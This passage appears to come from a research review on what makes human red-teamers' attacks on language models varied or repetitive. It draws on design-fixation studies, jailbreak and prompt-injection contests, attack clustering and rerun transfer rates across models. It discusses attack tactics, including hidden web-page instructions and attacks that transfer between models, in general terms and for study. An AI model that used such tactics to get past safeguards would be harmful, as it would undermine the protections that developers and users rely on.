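The published averages also suggest that success rates differed a lot between individual templates. The institute's template is in both the pair with examples and the pair with definitions, so the gap between those pairs comes from the other two templates, Anthropic's and Meta's. If each template supplied about the same number of usable attacks, those written with Anthropic's succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those written with Meta's, nearly twice the average difference between templates with and without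 examples.

Feffer and colleagues tried to allow for such differences with a statistical model. If $p$ is the chance that an attack succeeds, the model has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E + \beta_2 D + g + w + u_{\text{template}} + u_{\text{harm}} + u_{\text{target}}$$

Here $E$ and $D$ indicate whether the brief has examples and definitions, while $g$ and $w$ are the effects of its precision and length. The three $u$ terms let the success rate vary by template, type of harm and target. With the template term included, a difference counts as an effect of examples only if it stands out from the ordinary variation between templates.

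In the main experiment, the effect of examples was statistically significant even with the template term included. The evidence was weaker when a stronger, unnamed commercial model rewrote the briefs and wrote the attacks. Variation between templates was then about ten times as large, and the main test for examples gave a p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for definitions was 0.182. Both effects became highly significant once the researchers dropped the template term, which they describe as confirming the original findings. But the comparison needs that term, because without it attacks from the same template count as separate evidence about examples.

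The length of the brief was the strongest predictor in the main experiment. Short (18.0%) and long (19.2%) briefs did better than medium ones (14.9%). Adding examples makes a brief longer, so a future test of their effect would need to keep length constant, for example by replacing the examples with neutral text.

Even a reliable result would be about how often attacks succeeded, not how varied they were. Examples might raise the success rate by steering every attacker towards one effective tactic, or by helping each find a different one. Feffer and colleagues could check this by measuring the variety within each of their existing sets of 100 attacks and comparing templates with and without examples. They would need to compare briefs for the same harm and use the attacks as first written, since refining them with PAIR gives them features in common.

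### Signs of copying in the attacks

The attacks that Feffer and colleagues print contain some traces of the briefs. One rewritten version of Anthropic's brief suggests asking the AI to refuse to let the user edit its output and to claim that the user is "not capable" of making changes. One attack generated from Anthropic's template for autonomy harm makes almost exactly that request about edits to a customer-service reply. The attacker added the customer-service setting, but the idea and some of the wording match the brief.

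Details can also carry over when the brief lists them as things to avoid. A copyright version of Meta's brief rules out phrases such as "steal this" or "pirate this". One of the attacks from Meta's template is a request for a poem about a pirate who steals a book.

Other attacks moved further from their instructions. Only two of the 15 first drafts printed for the most specific copyright instructions mention *Snow Crash*. The attacks from Anthropic's template named a different novel, a phone and a brand of shoes. The attacker apparently treated *Snow Crash* as an example of the type of harm and looked for others like it.

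A template without examples can also influence the attacks people write. For self-harm, Gray Swan's template, which came from security testing, led to an attack that cast the target as a forum moderator with a tool for scanning posts. Anthropic's conversational template led to one that cast it as a therapist speaking to a client. Feffer and colleagues held the harm, its precision and the target fixed, so they attribute the difference to the templates.

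These are a few illustrations from thousands of attacks, so they cannot show how common copying was. The attacker also wrote some weak attacks. One of its first drafts, supposedly an attack on people's autonomy, was just a request to explain climate change. A person who understood the task probably wouldn't submit that, and might also follow an example less closely than a small model does.

### What a trial with human red-teamers would need

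Neither study randomly assigned human red-teamers to work with or without seed examples. Parmar and colleagues changed the examples shown to people who were writing questions rather than attacks, and Feffer and colleagues used models to write the attacks they studied. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with people, and they hope theirs will encourage such research.

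Such a trial would not need to be large. An organiser could ask everyone to seek the same harm from the same target, and put a worked attack in a random half of the briefs and neutral text of equal length in the rest. The organiser would mainly compare the share of people in each group whose first attack uses the tactic in the example.

If the example raised that share from 38% to 68%, as in the duration task, a trial would need about 43 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 8% to 32%, as in the Quoref task, would take almost the same number. Detecting an increase from 38% to only 53% would take about 170 people per group. Anthropic's 2022 exercise had 324 crowdworkers, nearly enough for two groups of that size.

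A third group could receive a list of topics instead of a worked attack. This would test whether topics narrow the harms people look for without narrowing their tactics. The organiser would have to let all three groups choose their own harms in a later part of the trial, then label harm and tactic separately.

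## Why do examples narrow ideas in some cases and improve them in others?

Parmar and colleagues found that examples lead question writers towards particular wording. Psychologists and design researchers have studied a similar effect since 1991, usually by asking people to invent objects and showing some of them an example first. None of the experiments below involved red-teamers, but people inventing a toy, like red-teamers and unlike writers of test questions, are asked for something new.

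### Cups, toys and creatures

Jansson and Smith ran the founding experiments in 1991. They asked engineering students and professional designers for designs such as a disposable cup that would not spill and a measuring cup for blind people. Half received a picture of an example design with the brief, and the other half received only the brief. According to Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, people who saw the example reproduced more of its features, even unsuitable ones, and the effect persisted when they were explicitly told to avoid a feature. They also tended to omit what the example lacked, such as an overflow device on the measuring cup.

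A cup has to work, so these participants might have copied because they couldn't think of another solution. Smith and colleagues therefore chose tasks with no wrong answers. They gave 94 psychology students 20 minutes to sketch as many new toys as they could, and another 20 minutes to sketch creatures for an imaginary planet like Earth. Before each task, some students studied three drawings for 90 seconds and handed them back. The toys in the drawings all involved a ball, electronics and a lot of physical activity, and the creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail.

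Students who saw no examples gave these features to their toys 22% of the time on average, compared with 35% for students who saw the examples. For creatures, the figures were 11% and 24%. Both groups produced about three ideas per task, so the examples changed what people drew without changing the number of ideas. The effect also varied by feature. The share of creatures with tails rose from 15% to 37%, while the share with four legs rose only from 14% to 19%, a difference that could easily be chance.

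A second experiment tested whether the effect wears off. Students who drew creatures straight after seeing the examples used the shared features 42% of the time, compared with 19% for students who drew at the same stage without examples. After a 23-minute delay, spent mostly designing toys, the figures were 26% and 10%. The gap was smaller after the delay, but not significantly so.

The third experiment tested whether a warning helps. Smith and colleagues divided 80 students into four equal groups and showed three of the groups the example creatures. They told one of those three groups that such examples restrict creativity and that its ideas should be as different from them as possible. They told another that the examples were among the best ideas so far and that similar ones would be preferable. The table gives the average share of each student's creatures that had each feature.

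| Group | Antennae | Tail | Four legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 20% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| Examples only | 21% | 34% | 20% | 25% |
| Examples, told to be different | 23% | 53% | 22% | 33% |
| Examples, told to be similar | 31% | 62% | 39% | 44% |

The students who were told to make something different from the examples used the examples' features more often than those who weren't, although the difference could be chance. Calculations from the published figures put the instruction's likely effect between a fall of about four percentage points and a rise of about twenty, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. The instruction also didn't say which features to avoid, so a student might have considered a swimming creature with a tail very different from a walking one with a tail.

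These groups were small, and the difference between 25% and 16% fell just short of significance, but later research supports the main finding. Marsh et al. (1996), in *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity*, found the same kind of copying in three more experiments. In *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, 303 participants worked on one design problem with instructions that ranged from strong encouragement to copy to strong discouragement. The examples affected the number and type of ideas, but the instructions did not. Smith and colleagues' students, in contrast, did copy more when asked to, but neither study found that discouragement prevented copying.

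### Fewer kinds of idea, but more unusual ones

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 43 design studies and found that examples had mixed effects. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories, as the fixation experiments would predict, but their ideas were also more novel. The fixation experiments alone would suggest that an organiser who wants new ideas should show no examples at all.

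Both results can be true because an example can reduce the variety of a person's ideas while making them more novel. Variety is the number of different kinds of idea a person has, and novelty is how unusual each idea is. Suppose two designers must invent a device that waters house plants while the owner is away. One sees no example and suggests a pump, a wick, a drip bottle, a timer and a moisture sensor, which are five familiar kinds of device. The other sees an example in which ice melts slowly into the pot, and suggests a frozen block, a gel that releases water as it dries and three more ways of storing water in a solid. The second designer's ideas are all of one kind, but it is a kind most people would never have thought of.

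Sio and colleagues offer much the same explanation. Without an example, people move between parts of the problem. A single unusual example may lead them to stay in one remote area and search it more thoroughly.

Sio and colleagues also found that the quality of ideas rose with the amount of copying. This is a correlation with at least two possible explanations. Copying a sensible example may bring in parts that already work, or better designers may be quicker to recognise which parts are worth keeping. Neither explanation would apply to the unsuitable features that Jansson and Smith's participants copied, so the benefit of copying presumably depends on the quality of the example.

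### Memory, guesswork and ideas already taken

Smith and colleagues attribute fixation to memory. People trying to recall a list tend to remember fewer of its items after hearing a few as a reminder, not counting the ones they heard, because those keep coming back to them. An example may block other ideas in the same way. People can also mistake a memory for their own invention, which would explain why a warning has so little effect.

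People may also copy on purpose because they think the organiser wants ideas like the example. Smith and colleagues designed their third experiment to test this. They argue that if students had already been trying to imitate the examples, asking them to imitate would have had no effect, and asking them to differ would have reduced copying. But asking them to imitate did have an effect, and asking them to differ did not reduce copying. This is good evidence that guessing what the organiser wanted was not the main cause of copying among these students, who had nothing to gain from pleasing anyone, but it is weaker evidence about people who hope to win a prize.

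In *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) question the memory explanation. They cite an experiment by Landau and colleagues in which people copied less when the procedure made them pay more attention to where their ideas came from, for example by keeping the examples in view. Smith and colleagues took the examples away before the students began to draw, which may have made unintended copying more likely.

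Perttula and Liikkanen also propose that examples may use up ideas people were likely to have anyway, which they call the sampling probability effect. If the brief already shows a pump, a designer who would have thought of a pump can no longer offer it as a new idea. This can reduce the number of new ideas even if the example doesn't influence how people think.

To test this, Perttula and Liikkanen gave 16 mechanical engineering students 20 minutes to design an automatic plant-watering device while thinking aloud. Eight could see four different examples throughout and were told not to replicate them. The researchers then classified how each design stored, regulated and moved the water, and how it powered the device.

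| Average per student | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Categories of solution | 12.9 | 13.0 |
| Categories not in the examples | 6.0 | 13.0 |

The students who saw examples covered as many categories as those who didn't, and they were no more likely to use the categories in the examples. The only significant difference between the groups was in the last row, which Perttula and Liikkanen take as evidence that the examples had already taken ideas the students were likely to come up with.

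The last row is not a fair comparison, however. The figure for students without examples is 13.0 in both of the lower rows, so it apparently includes categories that appeared in the examples. These students also drew separate tanks, timers and pumps, but those categories seem to have been removed only from the count for students who had seen them in the brief.

The same mistake would be easy to make in red-teaming. Suppose one of two groups of red-teamers sees a brief with four example tactics, and both groups then use the same ten tactics, including those four. An organiser who excludes the four only for the group that saw them will credit that group with six new tactics and the other with ten, although both searched equally widely. To compare the groups fairly, the organiser has to exclude the same tactics for both.

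Used-up ideas cannot explain why Smith and colleagues' students drew more tails after seeing examples with tails. With only eight students per group, Perttula and Liikkanen could also have missed a moderate rise in copying. They suggest that their results differ from earlier ones because their examples were more varied, their students produced about nine ideas instead of three or four, and the problem was easy to solve in other ways.

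The recordings also show examples helping. Of the 47 solutions that went beyond the examples, 13 came just after a student had referred to an example. Students also deliberately kept part of an earlier design and changed the rest. A designer who keeps the tank and replaces the pump has copied something but still made progress, which a simple count of copied features would not measure.

### Which examples help

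Unusual examples seem to help most. Sio and colleagues found larger gains in novelty and quality when examples were less common, and Perttula and Liikkanen cite earlier work in which people copied common ideas the most. A common example probably directs people to ideas they would have reached first anyway, while an unusual one gives them a starting point they might never have found.

Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2014) suggest in *The impacts of examples on creative design* that an example's effect depends on how it changes the object being designed. A restrictive example keeps the object's definition and attributes the same, while an expansive one adds an unexpected attribute. In two studies, people who saw a restrictive example proposed less original solutions than people who saw expansive ones. We can't tell from this comparison alone how much of the difference came from the restrictive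 example reducing originality and how much from the expansive ones increasing it.

A task from *Understanding fixation effects in creativity*, a related paper, illustrates the distinction. People had to find a way to drop a hen's egg from ten metres without breaking it. Wrapping the egg in padding would be a restrictive idea, because the egg stays ordinary. Freezing it first would be expansive, because it gives the egg a property that people don't expect.

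An example can also be distant, which means it comes from a different problem. The melting ice is unusual but not distant, because it is a solution to the watering problem itself. The evidence conflicts on whether distance helps. Purcell and Gero reported less fixation with distant examples in 1992, but Chan, Dow and Schunn reported in 2015 that near examples can be more useful to designers who work by analogy.

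Sio and colleagues found that fewer examples were better and that a single uncommon one helped most. But the effect of adding examples probably depends on how alike they are. Smith and colleagues gave all three of their example creatures the same features, which may have led participants to think every creature should have them. Perttula and Liikkanen's four example watering devices worked in different ways and did not detectably increase copying. Parmar and colleagues found that longer lists did not necessarily prevent copying, which makes sense if many of the examples follow one pattern.

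Expertise does not reliably protect people from fixation. Jansson and Smith found fixation in experienced designers as well as students. Perttula and Liikkanen describe experiments by Purcell and Gero in which designers became fixated only when the example used principles from their own field. An expert may therefore be more vulnerable than a beginner to an example that looks like a standard solution. If the same is true of red-teamers, a security professional shown a textbook injection might stay closer to it than someone who had never seen one before.

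### Examples from a client with a prize to give

Companies that run idea contests often publish examples of what they want, whereas the participants in most of these experiments had no client to satisfy. *Seeker Exemplars and Quantitative Ideation Outcomes in Crowdsourcing Contests* reports an experiment on such examples, some about the contest's own problem and others about an unrelated one. The researchers counted how many ideas contestants found, shortlisted and submitted.

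Neither kind of example increased any of these numbers, and some examples reduced them. Contestants who submitted fewer ideas also tended to submit worse ones on average. Low effort could explain both, so this doesn't show that submitting fewer ideas lowered their quality.

Examples did not reduce the number of ideas in Smith and colleagues' first experiment or in Perttula and Liikkanen's. The contest may explain the difference, because contestants can use an example to work out what the client prefers. The paper also suggests that they favour ideas that feel familiar or confirm what they already believe. Someone who thinks they know what the client wants may stop searching sooner.

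This could also happen in red-teaming, depending on how the organiser judges attacks. Contestants gain little by guessing the organiser's tastes if an attack succeeds only when an agent carries out a specified action. But if a person grades attacks for severity or creativity, a sample attack in the brief also suggests what that person likes.

### What probably applies to red-teaming

The finding most likely to apply to red-teaming is that people copy examples without meaning to. It appears when people design cups, toys and creatures, and among professionals as well as students. Asking red-teamers not to reuse the examples is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

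Red-teamers may also copy a tactic without copying any of its wording. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999) showed people example creatures whose shared features all suggested hostility. The participants then gave their own creatures hostile features that appeared in none of the examples. Red-teamers might similarly reuse a sample attack's tactic in a new setting, and Self-BLEU would not detect it.

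Red-teamers may also overlook what the examples leave out. If every sample attack is a single message in English, they may not think of long conversations or other languages, much as Jansson and Smith's participants left out the overflow device. Nobody seems to have tested this with red-teamers.

The main difference between red-teaming and Jansson and Smith's design experiments is that an attack has to work. Nobody tested the cups in those experiments, so the participants never learned that a feature they had copied was bad. A red-teamer who copies an outdated attack usually gets a refusal within seconds and has a reason to try something else. Bad examples may therefore do less lasting harm in red-teaming than in design. Good examples may cause more copying, since a red-teamer who finds that the sample attack works has little reason to abandon it.

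For the same reason, the link Sio and colleagues found between copying and quality may not hold for attacks. Unlike a good cup design, which stays good after other people copy it, a successful attack may stop working once developers train their models against it, as OpenAI found when it replayed old contest attacks against GPT-5.6. Copying from an old attack library could therefore lower the success rate, while copying a recent attack on the same model could raise it. Novelty alone isn't enough either, because a highly original attack that fails is of little use for training.

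An example's novelty also depends on what red-teamers already know. An instruction hidden in a web page would broaden the ideas of a crowdworker who thinks of an attack as a message typed to a chatbot, because it changes where an attack can come from, but it is the standard method for contestants in a prompt-injection competition. Organisers would have to choose unusual examples for a particular group of red-teamers and replace them as they become familiar.

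The effect of examples may weaken over time. Perttula and Liikkanen suspect that fixation is strongest at the start. Most fixation experiments lasted about 20 minutes and collected three or four ideas from each person, so the results may apply fairly well to crowdworkers who write five attacks in half an hour, but less well to professionals who work on a single target for two weeks.

Finally, design researchers usually measure how widely each person searches, while a company that commissions red-teaming needs variety across the whole collection. Suppose ten red-teamers write five attacks each. Without examples, they each spread their attacks evenly over the same five well-known tactics, so the collection's effective number of tactics is 5. If each sees a different unusual tactic and uses nothing else, each person's variety falls from 5 to 1, but the collection's rises to 10. If all ten see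 the same unusual tactic and use nothing else, the collection's variety also falls to 1. Real red-teamers would not follow an example so closely, but the same amount of fixation could widen or narrow a collection depending on whether they see different examples or the same one.

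## What happens when attackers see one another's attacks?

An attack can spread through a company's attack library, a chat channel where colleagues swap successes, or a public post. Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, published 537 successful attack conversations and defended this partly by arguing that similar datasets already circulate widely. A red-teamer who has never opened a company's library may therefore know much of what is in it. One person can also reuse a successful attack many times, changing a few words for each new target.

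Some organisers make past attacks public as part of the exercise. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest on Gray Swan's platform, which continuously added submitted attacks to open benchmarks and live leaderboards. After the 2025 prompt-injection contest on the same platform, Dziemian and colleagues released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked against Qwen, an open-weight model, but failed against every closed model. Newcomers who study them will learn from some of the contest's weaker attacks.

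Nobody seems to have run an experiment that shows some red-teamers their colleagues' attacks and hides them from the rest. The closest experiments come from design and innovation contests.

### Visible and hidden contest entries

For *The Impact of Visibility in Innovation Tournaments*, Wooten and Ulrich (2015) ran eight week-long logo contests on two commercial design sites. They grouped the contests into four pairs, and the two products in each pair were similar. In one contest of each pair, designers could see every logo others had entered. In the other, they could see only who had entered and how the entries scored. The winners received \$237 or \$250. The contests drew 665 logos from 224 designers, and 40 people from the target market rated the logos for quality on a five-point scale.

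| Products | Entries, visible | Entries, hidden | Best rating, visible | Best rating, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salsa and barbecue sauce | 57 | 82 | 3.65 | 3.75 |
| Headphones and speakers | 192 | 53 | 3.70 | 3.26 |
| Coffee and tea | 91 | 69 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| Cat and dog products | 81 | 40 | 3.40 | 3.35 |

Wooten and Ulrich estimate that making entries visible added about 39 entries per contest, a rise of 60%. The increase came from about 12 more designers taking part, since designers submitted roughly three logos each whether or not they could see other people's. Much of the gap comes from the headphones contest, and in the first pair the hidden contest drew more entries. But they found the same pattern in 44,582 other logo contests on one of the sites, where hiding the entries reduced participation about as much as cutting the prize by 23%. They think visible entries make it easier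 to get started.

The researchers measured similarity by having 89 students sort printed logos into piles. Two logos' similarity was the share of times that students put them in the same pile when they could have. Average similarity was 0.193 in visible contests and 0.170 in hidden ones, and nearly all the difference arose on the first day. In the researchers' model, a new logo's average similarity to earlier ones on that day was roughly 0.7 in visible contests and 0.2 in hidden ones. From the second day on, the estimate was about 0.2 in both.

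This suggests that copying is mainly an early problem. Wooten and Ulrich think later designers' ideas spread out because they had more logos to draw on. But averaging similarity over all earlier entries can also hide copying as the collection grows. A logo that copies one earlier logo and is unrelated to the rest has an average similarity of about 0.5 if there are two earlier logos, but about 0.01 if there are a hundred. An organiser who tracks attacks this way could wrongly conclude that copying had stopped. Comparing each attack with the most similar earlier one would avoid this problem.

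Quality varied more in the hidden contests. Wider variation usually helps a client who needs only one logo, because it makes an exceptional entry more likely. But the visible contest produced the better winner in two pairs and the hidden contest in the other two. Visible contests may have made up for their narrower spread by attracting more entries.

The effect also depended on the designer. Those who entered only once did better work when they could see a strong entry. When they couldn't, their work got worse as the best score so far went up, perhaps because the high score discouraged them. Among designers who entered repeatedly, those with good earlier entries improved more when other people's logos were hidden. If red-teamers respond like these designers, sharing attacks would help occasional crowdworkers more than experienced professionals.

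Designers chose which contests to enter, so some of these differences may reflect who took part. Wooten and Ulrich found that designers on the two sites had similar experience and skill, but they could not assign people at random.

### When other people's ideas get in the way

Seeing many rival ideas can also make people less creative. In five later experiments, researchers varied how many earlier ideas people saw or how a website displayed them. The first took place in six real contests on a European innovation platform, where 540 people saw either two or ten ideas before submitting their own. The best idea from each person who saw ten was slightly less original, scoring 2.38 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.63 for those who saw two.

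In the second experiment, 400 people saw 5 or 50 unusual uses for a brick and then suggested others. When the researchers described the earlier ideas as competitors, the best ideas from people who saw 50 scored lower for innovativeness (2.82 on a five-point scale) than the best ideas from people who saw 5 (3.05). When the researchers described them as examples, the number shown made no clear difference to that score.

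The third experiment looked at why, using 984 participants who all competed under a rule against copying. Some instructions stressed that the rule limited what people could propose, while others stressed that people could still express their own ideas freely. With the first wording, seeing 50 ideas instead of 5 lowered the average score of people's best ideas from 2.76 to 2.51. With the second, it raised the score from 2.68 to 2.79. The harm from seeing more ideas seems to come largely from feeling that the rules and the existing ideas leave little room.

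In a fourth experiment, 1,000 people saw 3, 10 or 100 rival ideas, and their best ideas scored 3.63, 3.47 and 3.42 respectively. The drop between 3 and 10 was larger for people who said they knew more about the subject. The fifth experiment, with 828 people in three real contests, tested ways to reduce this effect. Best ideas averaged 4.36 out of 7 when the site listed every earlier idea, 4.49 when it showed only four, and 4.62 when it grouped similar ideas. None of the five experiments included a group that saw no ideas, so the results support showing fewer ideas or organising them better, but not hiding them all.

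These contests rewarded originality, so an idea was no use once someone else had submitted it. Red-teaming, however, often rewards success. If the organiser pays for every successful attack, it makes sense for red-teamers to copy the ones they see working. Seeing other people's attacks may then produce more successes and less variety. It is more likely to discourage red-teamers where the organiser rejects attacks that resemble earlier ones.

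### What happens when copying pays

Programming contests more closely resemble red-teaming that rewards success. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) studied 14 years of contests in which people could build on one another's programs. Performance rose during each contest, mostly through small changes to the current best entry. Successful tweaks outnumbered successful leaps to something substantially different by 16 to 1. As contestants concentrated on refining the best solutions, the programs became less varied.

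A company that needs one good program loses little from this, but one that wants to find the different ways its model can fail loses more, because sixteen refinements of one attack may all reveal the same weakness. The leaps also varied far more in performance than the tweaks did, so a red-teamer who is paid for each successful attack has good reason to make a small change to a known attack and leave the riskier search to someone else.

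Some people still try new things when they can see others' work. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), a second study of these contests, found that most progress came from people who switched flexibly between copying and trying something new. People who always copied or always innovated contributed less. This is an argument for letting red-teamers see some earlier work, provided they also have a reason to try something different.

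### Near-identical attacks in the prompt-injection contest

The 2025 contest run by Dziemian and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence from human red-teaming. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios. A single person wrote every attack in the group, so these versions did not come from contestants copying one another.

The researchers found such groups by computing embeddings of successful attacks and linking any two with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Each connected set formed a cluster, and they kept the clusters that covered at least three scenarios.

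| Cluster | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The first four clusters show people reusing their own attacks, although we can't tell where they got the original idea. Only the fifth could show contestants copying one another, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that those contestants may have written similar attacks because they already knew the same techniques. The fifth cluster also covers only three scenarios, so some of the similarity may come from its subject matter.

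The contestants were competing for money, so they had some reason not to tell rivals about a good attack. The number of successes also rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. If an effective attack had spread quickly, we might expect the success rate to climb. This is weak evidence against copying, since people may have moved on to harder targets as they learned.

There is better evidence that the models share weaknesses. The researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 contest models and two others. Of these, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen never worked on Opus. But some contestants may have tried an attack on Opus only after it had beaten weaker models, which would inflate the success rates of the Opus attacks.

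Reruns like these show that one text can beat several models, but not how several people came to write similar texts. A shared weakness makes people more likely to find the same attack independently, but it also gives them more reason to copy the attack, because it will work on more models. To distinguish copying from independent discovery, the organisers would have to know what each contestant had seen before writing, including anything read outside the contest.

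### What removing exact duplicates leaves in

Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates only among attacks on the same model in the same scenario. The same text could therefore appear 13 times for one scenario, once for each model. Any slightly altered version counted as a new attack. Under these rules, 63 attacks with an average similarity of 0.92 all stayed in the data.

The remaining repetition affects the contest's figures on strategies. The researchers used language models to label the attempts with 27 strategies, about four per attempt, and ranked the strategies by success rate. They acknowledge that a person who used one strategy many times could bias the results, but they saw no clearly correct way to remove such attempts. A strategy may therefore rank high partly because a skilled and persistent person preferred it.

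Deleting every close copy would remove evidence that nearly the same text works in 21 scenarios, which is useful for a developer to know. But to find out whether people have converged, an organiser should count how many contestants used each strategy, so that one person's 63 versions count once.

Clusters based on embeddings can also miss shared tactics, since embeddings usually reflect the harm more than the tactic. Two contestants' attacks could easily fall below the 0.8 cut-off if they used the same tactic in different scenarios. The five clusters therefore identify reused text fairly well but probably underestimate how many people used the same tactics.

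### What later attackers knew at Scale AI

In 2024, Li and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, took a different approach by having each red-teamer start from scratch, with no information about what the others had done. They asked experienced red-teamers to attack four models built to resist harmful requests, using the same 240 requests for each model. The first person had up to 30 minutes to make the model comply. If that person got only part of an answer, a second person could try. If a reviewer rejected what had looked like a complete success, a third person made another attempt.

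Li and colleagues chose this arrangement because varied attempts by different people should make success more likely. A second red-teamer who reads the first one's transcript may spend the half hour trying to fix an attack that was never going to work, but one who hasn't read it may repeat the same mistakes. Nobody in the exercise passed on their notes, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

The red-teamers were also not fully independent. They all received the same training, and their employer had developed a list of seven tactics over dozens of commercial projects. Keeping them apart prevented them from anchoring on the previous attempt, but they had still all learned the same ideas beforehand.

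Even so, the red-teamers did not all settle on one tactic. They labelled each successful attack with its main tactic, and the published counts give an effective number of tactics between 3.9 and 5.3 for each model. Against a model called DERTA, the main tactic in 111 of the 211 successes (53%) was to ask directly for the harmful content, compared with 14% against another model, LAT. Since everyone had the same training, much of the difference probably comes from the models themselves. The group also changed during the exercise, so who worked on which model may have mattered too. These counts include only successes, so they don't show how varied the failed attempts were.

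### AI assistants as a shared source of ideas

Keeping red-teamers apart may do little to make their attacks more varied if they all ask the same AI assistant for ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked people to write short stories and gave some of them story ideas from a language model. Evaluators judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially for less creative writers. But these stories were also more similar to one another than those written without AI ideas.

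Each writer therefore had a good reason to accept the help, even though it made the collection less varied. Red-teamers could face the same problem. Two people who ask an assistant how to approach the same target may get much the same answer. Their attacks would then look like independent discoveries, since neither had seen the other's work or opened an attack library.

The outcome probably depends on how people use the assistant. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind*, a later review, lists expertise, how people phrase their requests and how much they rely on the answers among the factors. Someone who asks for ten approaches and rejects the obvious ones may search more widely than they would alone, while someone who submits the first suggestion adds little to what the assistant would have given anyone.

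*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) illustrates the second case. Participants who only pasted the text of a challenge into an AI system did no better than AI systems working alone. They were solving security challenges, not trying to make a model misbehave, and the comparison rests on a few teams. But the result suggests that a company could hire many red-teamers and get mostly one assistant's ideas.

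The closest figures from AI red-teaming are about automation more generally. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts on Crucible, a practice platform with 30 challenges involving language models. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks. Automated attempts had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Users chose whether to automate, so the more skilled ones may have been more likely to do it. The figures also measure success rather than variety, and a program may succeed often by sending a thousand versions of one idea.

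The paper recommends that people devise the initial strategy and leave the systematic testing to software. That division would protect variety only if people came up with the strategies themselves. If an assistant suggested the strategies too, its tendencies could affect the whole exercise. An assistant trained specifically to attack might be especially repetitive, given how much variety Tava's attacking models lost during training.

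An organiser could test this by assigning all the red-teamers the same harm and target and giving a random half of them access to an assistant. The main comparison should be the effective number of tactics across each group, because measuring each person's variety would miss the effect that Doshi and Hauser found. Without such a trial, organisers can at least ask people to record when they used an assistant and which one.

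### What attack libraries are good for

Attack libraries can still be worth the risk of some copying, and they probably help beginners most. In the logo contests, designers who entered only once did better when they could see good work. Similarly, the less creative writers gained most from an AI's ideas. A new red-teamer working out the basic tactics alone may spend days on what colleagues could explain in an hour. No experiment seems to have measured how much time a library saves.

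Beginners may not need complete attacks for this. Scale AI's list describes seven tactics in general terms. Li and colleagues also asked red-teamers to explain their reasoning for each successful attack and to note other ideas they had tried. Notes on failures are particularly useful because a library of successes alone can't show that five people have already tried an idea and failed.

Libraries can also reduce repeated work, though perhaps only modestly. Wooten and Ulrich cite research by Kornish and Ulrich in which fewer than 13% of the ideas people produced separately were redundant. Red-teamers may repeat one another more often because they are all looking for weaknesses in the same target.

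Organisers can prevent some repetition without showing red-teamers one another's attacks. When Li and colleagues tested whether a model still held dangerous biological knowledge that its developers had tried to remove, they let red-teamers choose any questions that a colleague had not already taken. This rule kept people from working on the same question but did not reveal anyone's methods.

Combining old and new attacks can also work better than using either alone. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an automated system that chooses from a library of attacks and adds new ones. The system's success rate was 0.75 with only attacks that people had developed and 0.78 with only attacks that it had proposed. With both, the rate was 0.82 according to the paper's table and 0.86 according to its text. A person may use a library of attacks differently from an automated system, however.

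The strongest reason to keep old attacks is to check whether old failures return. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Without the old attacks, a company would have to guess whether a lower success rate meant a safer model or weaker red-teamers.

But one failed rerun does not prove that a developer has fixed the problem. The researchers found that a successful attack often failed when they repeated it on the same model. If an attack works half the time, a single rerun will fail half the time, while five independent reruns will all fail only about 3% of the time.

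Software can do these checks by running the library's stored attacks on each new model, so red-teamers can look for new failures without seeing those attacks.

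## What does feedback on what worked do to the next attack?

Red-teamers usually find out whether their own attacks worked, even if they never see a colleague's. This feedback shows them which attacks are worth repeating, so it can narrow what they try even when the brief contains no examples. No published experiment seems to have given success feedback to some human red-teamers and withheld it from others, so most of the evidence comes from design contests and automated attackers.

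### Repeating a success or trying something new

Economists and computer scientists use "exploiting" to mean repeating a known success and "exploring" to mean trying something uncertain. Which is better depends partly on how many attempts remain.

Suppose a red-teamer has a tactic that works 30% of the time and an idea for a new one. There is a one-in-five chance that the new tactic is good and works 60% of the time. Otherwise it works only 5% of the time. Its expected success rate is

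$$0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.16$$

For a single attempt, the old tactic is nearly twice as likely to succeed. But testing the new one also gives the red-teamer information about whether it is good. If the first attempt succeeds, the chance that the new tactic is good rises from 20% to 75%, and its expected success rate rises to about 46%. The red-teamer can try it once, keep it if it works and go back to the old tactic if it doesn't.

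| Attempts left | Expected successes, old tactic only | Expected successes, new tactic tried once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 15.0 | 16.1 |

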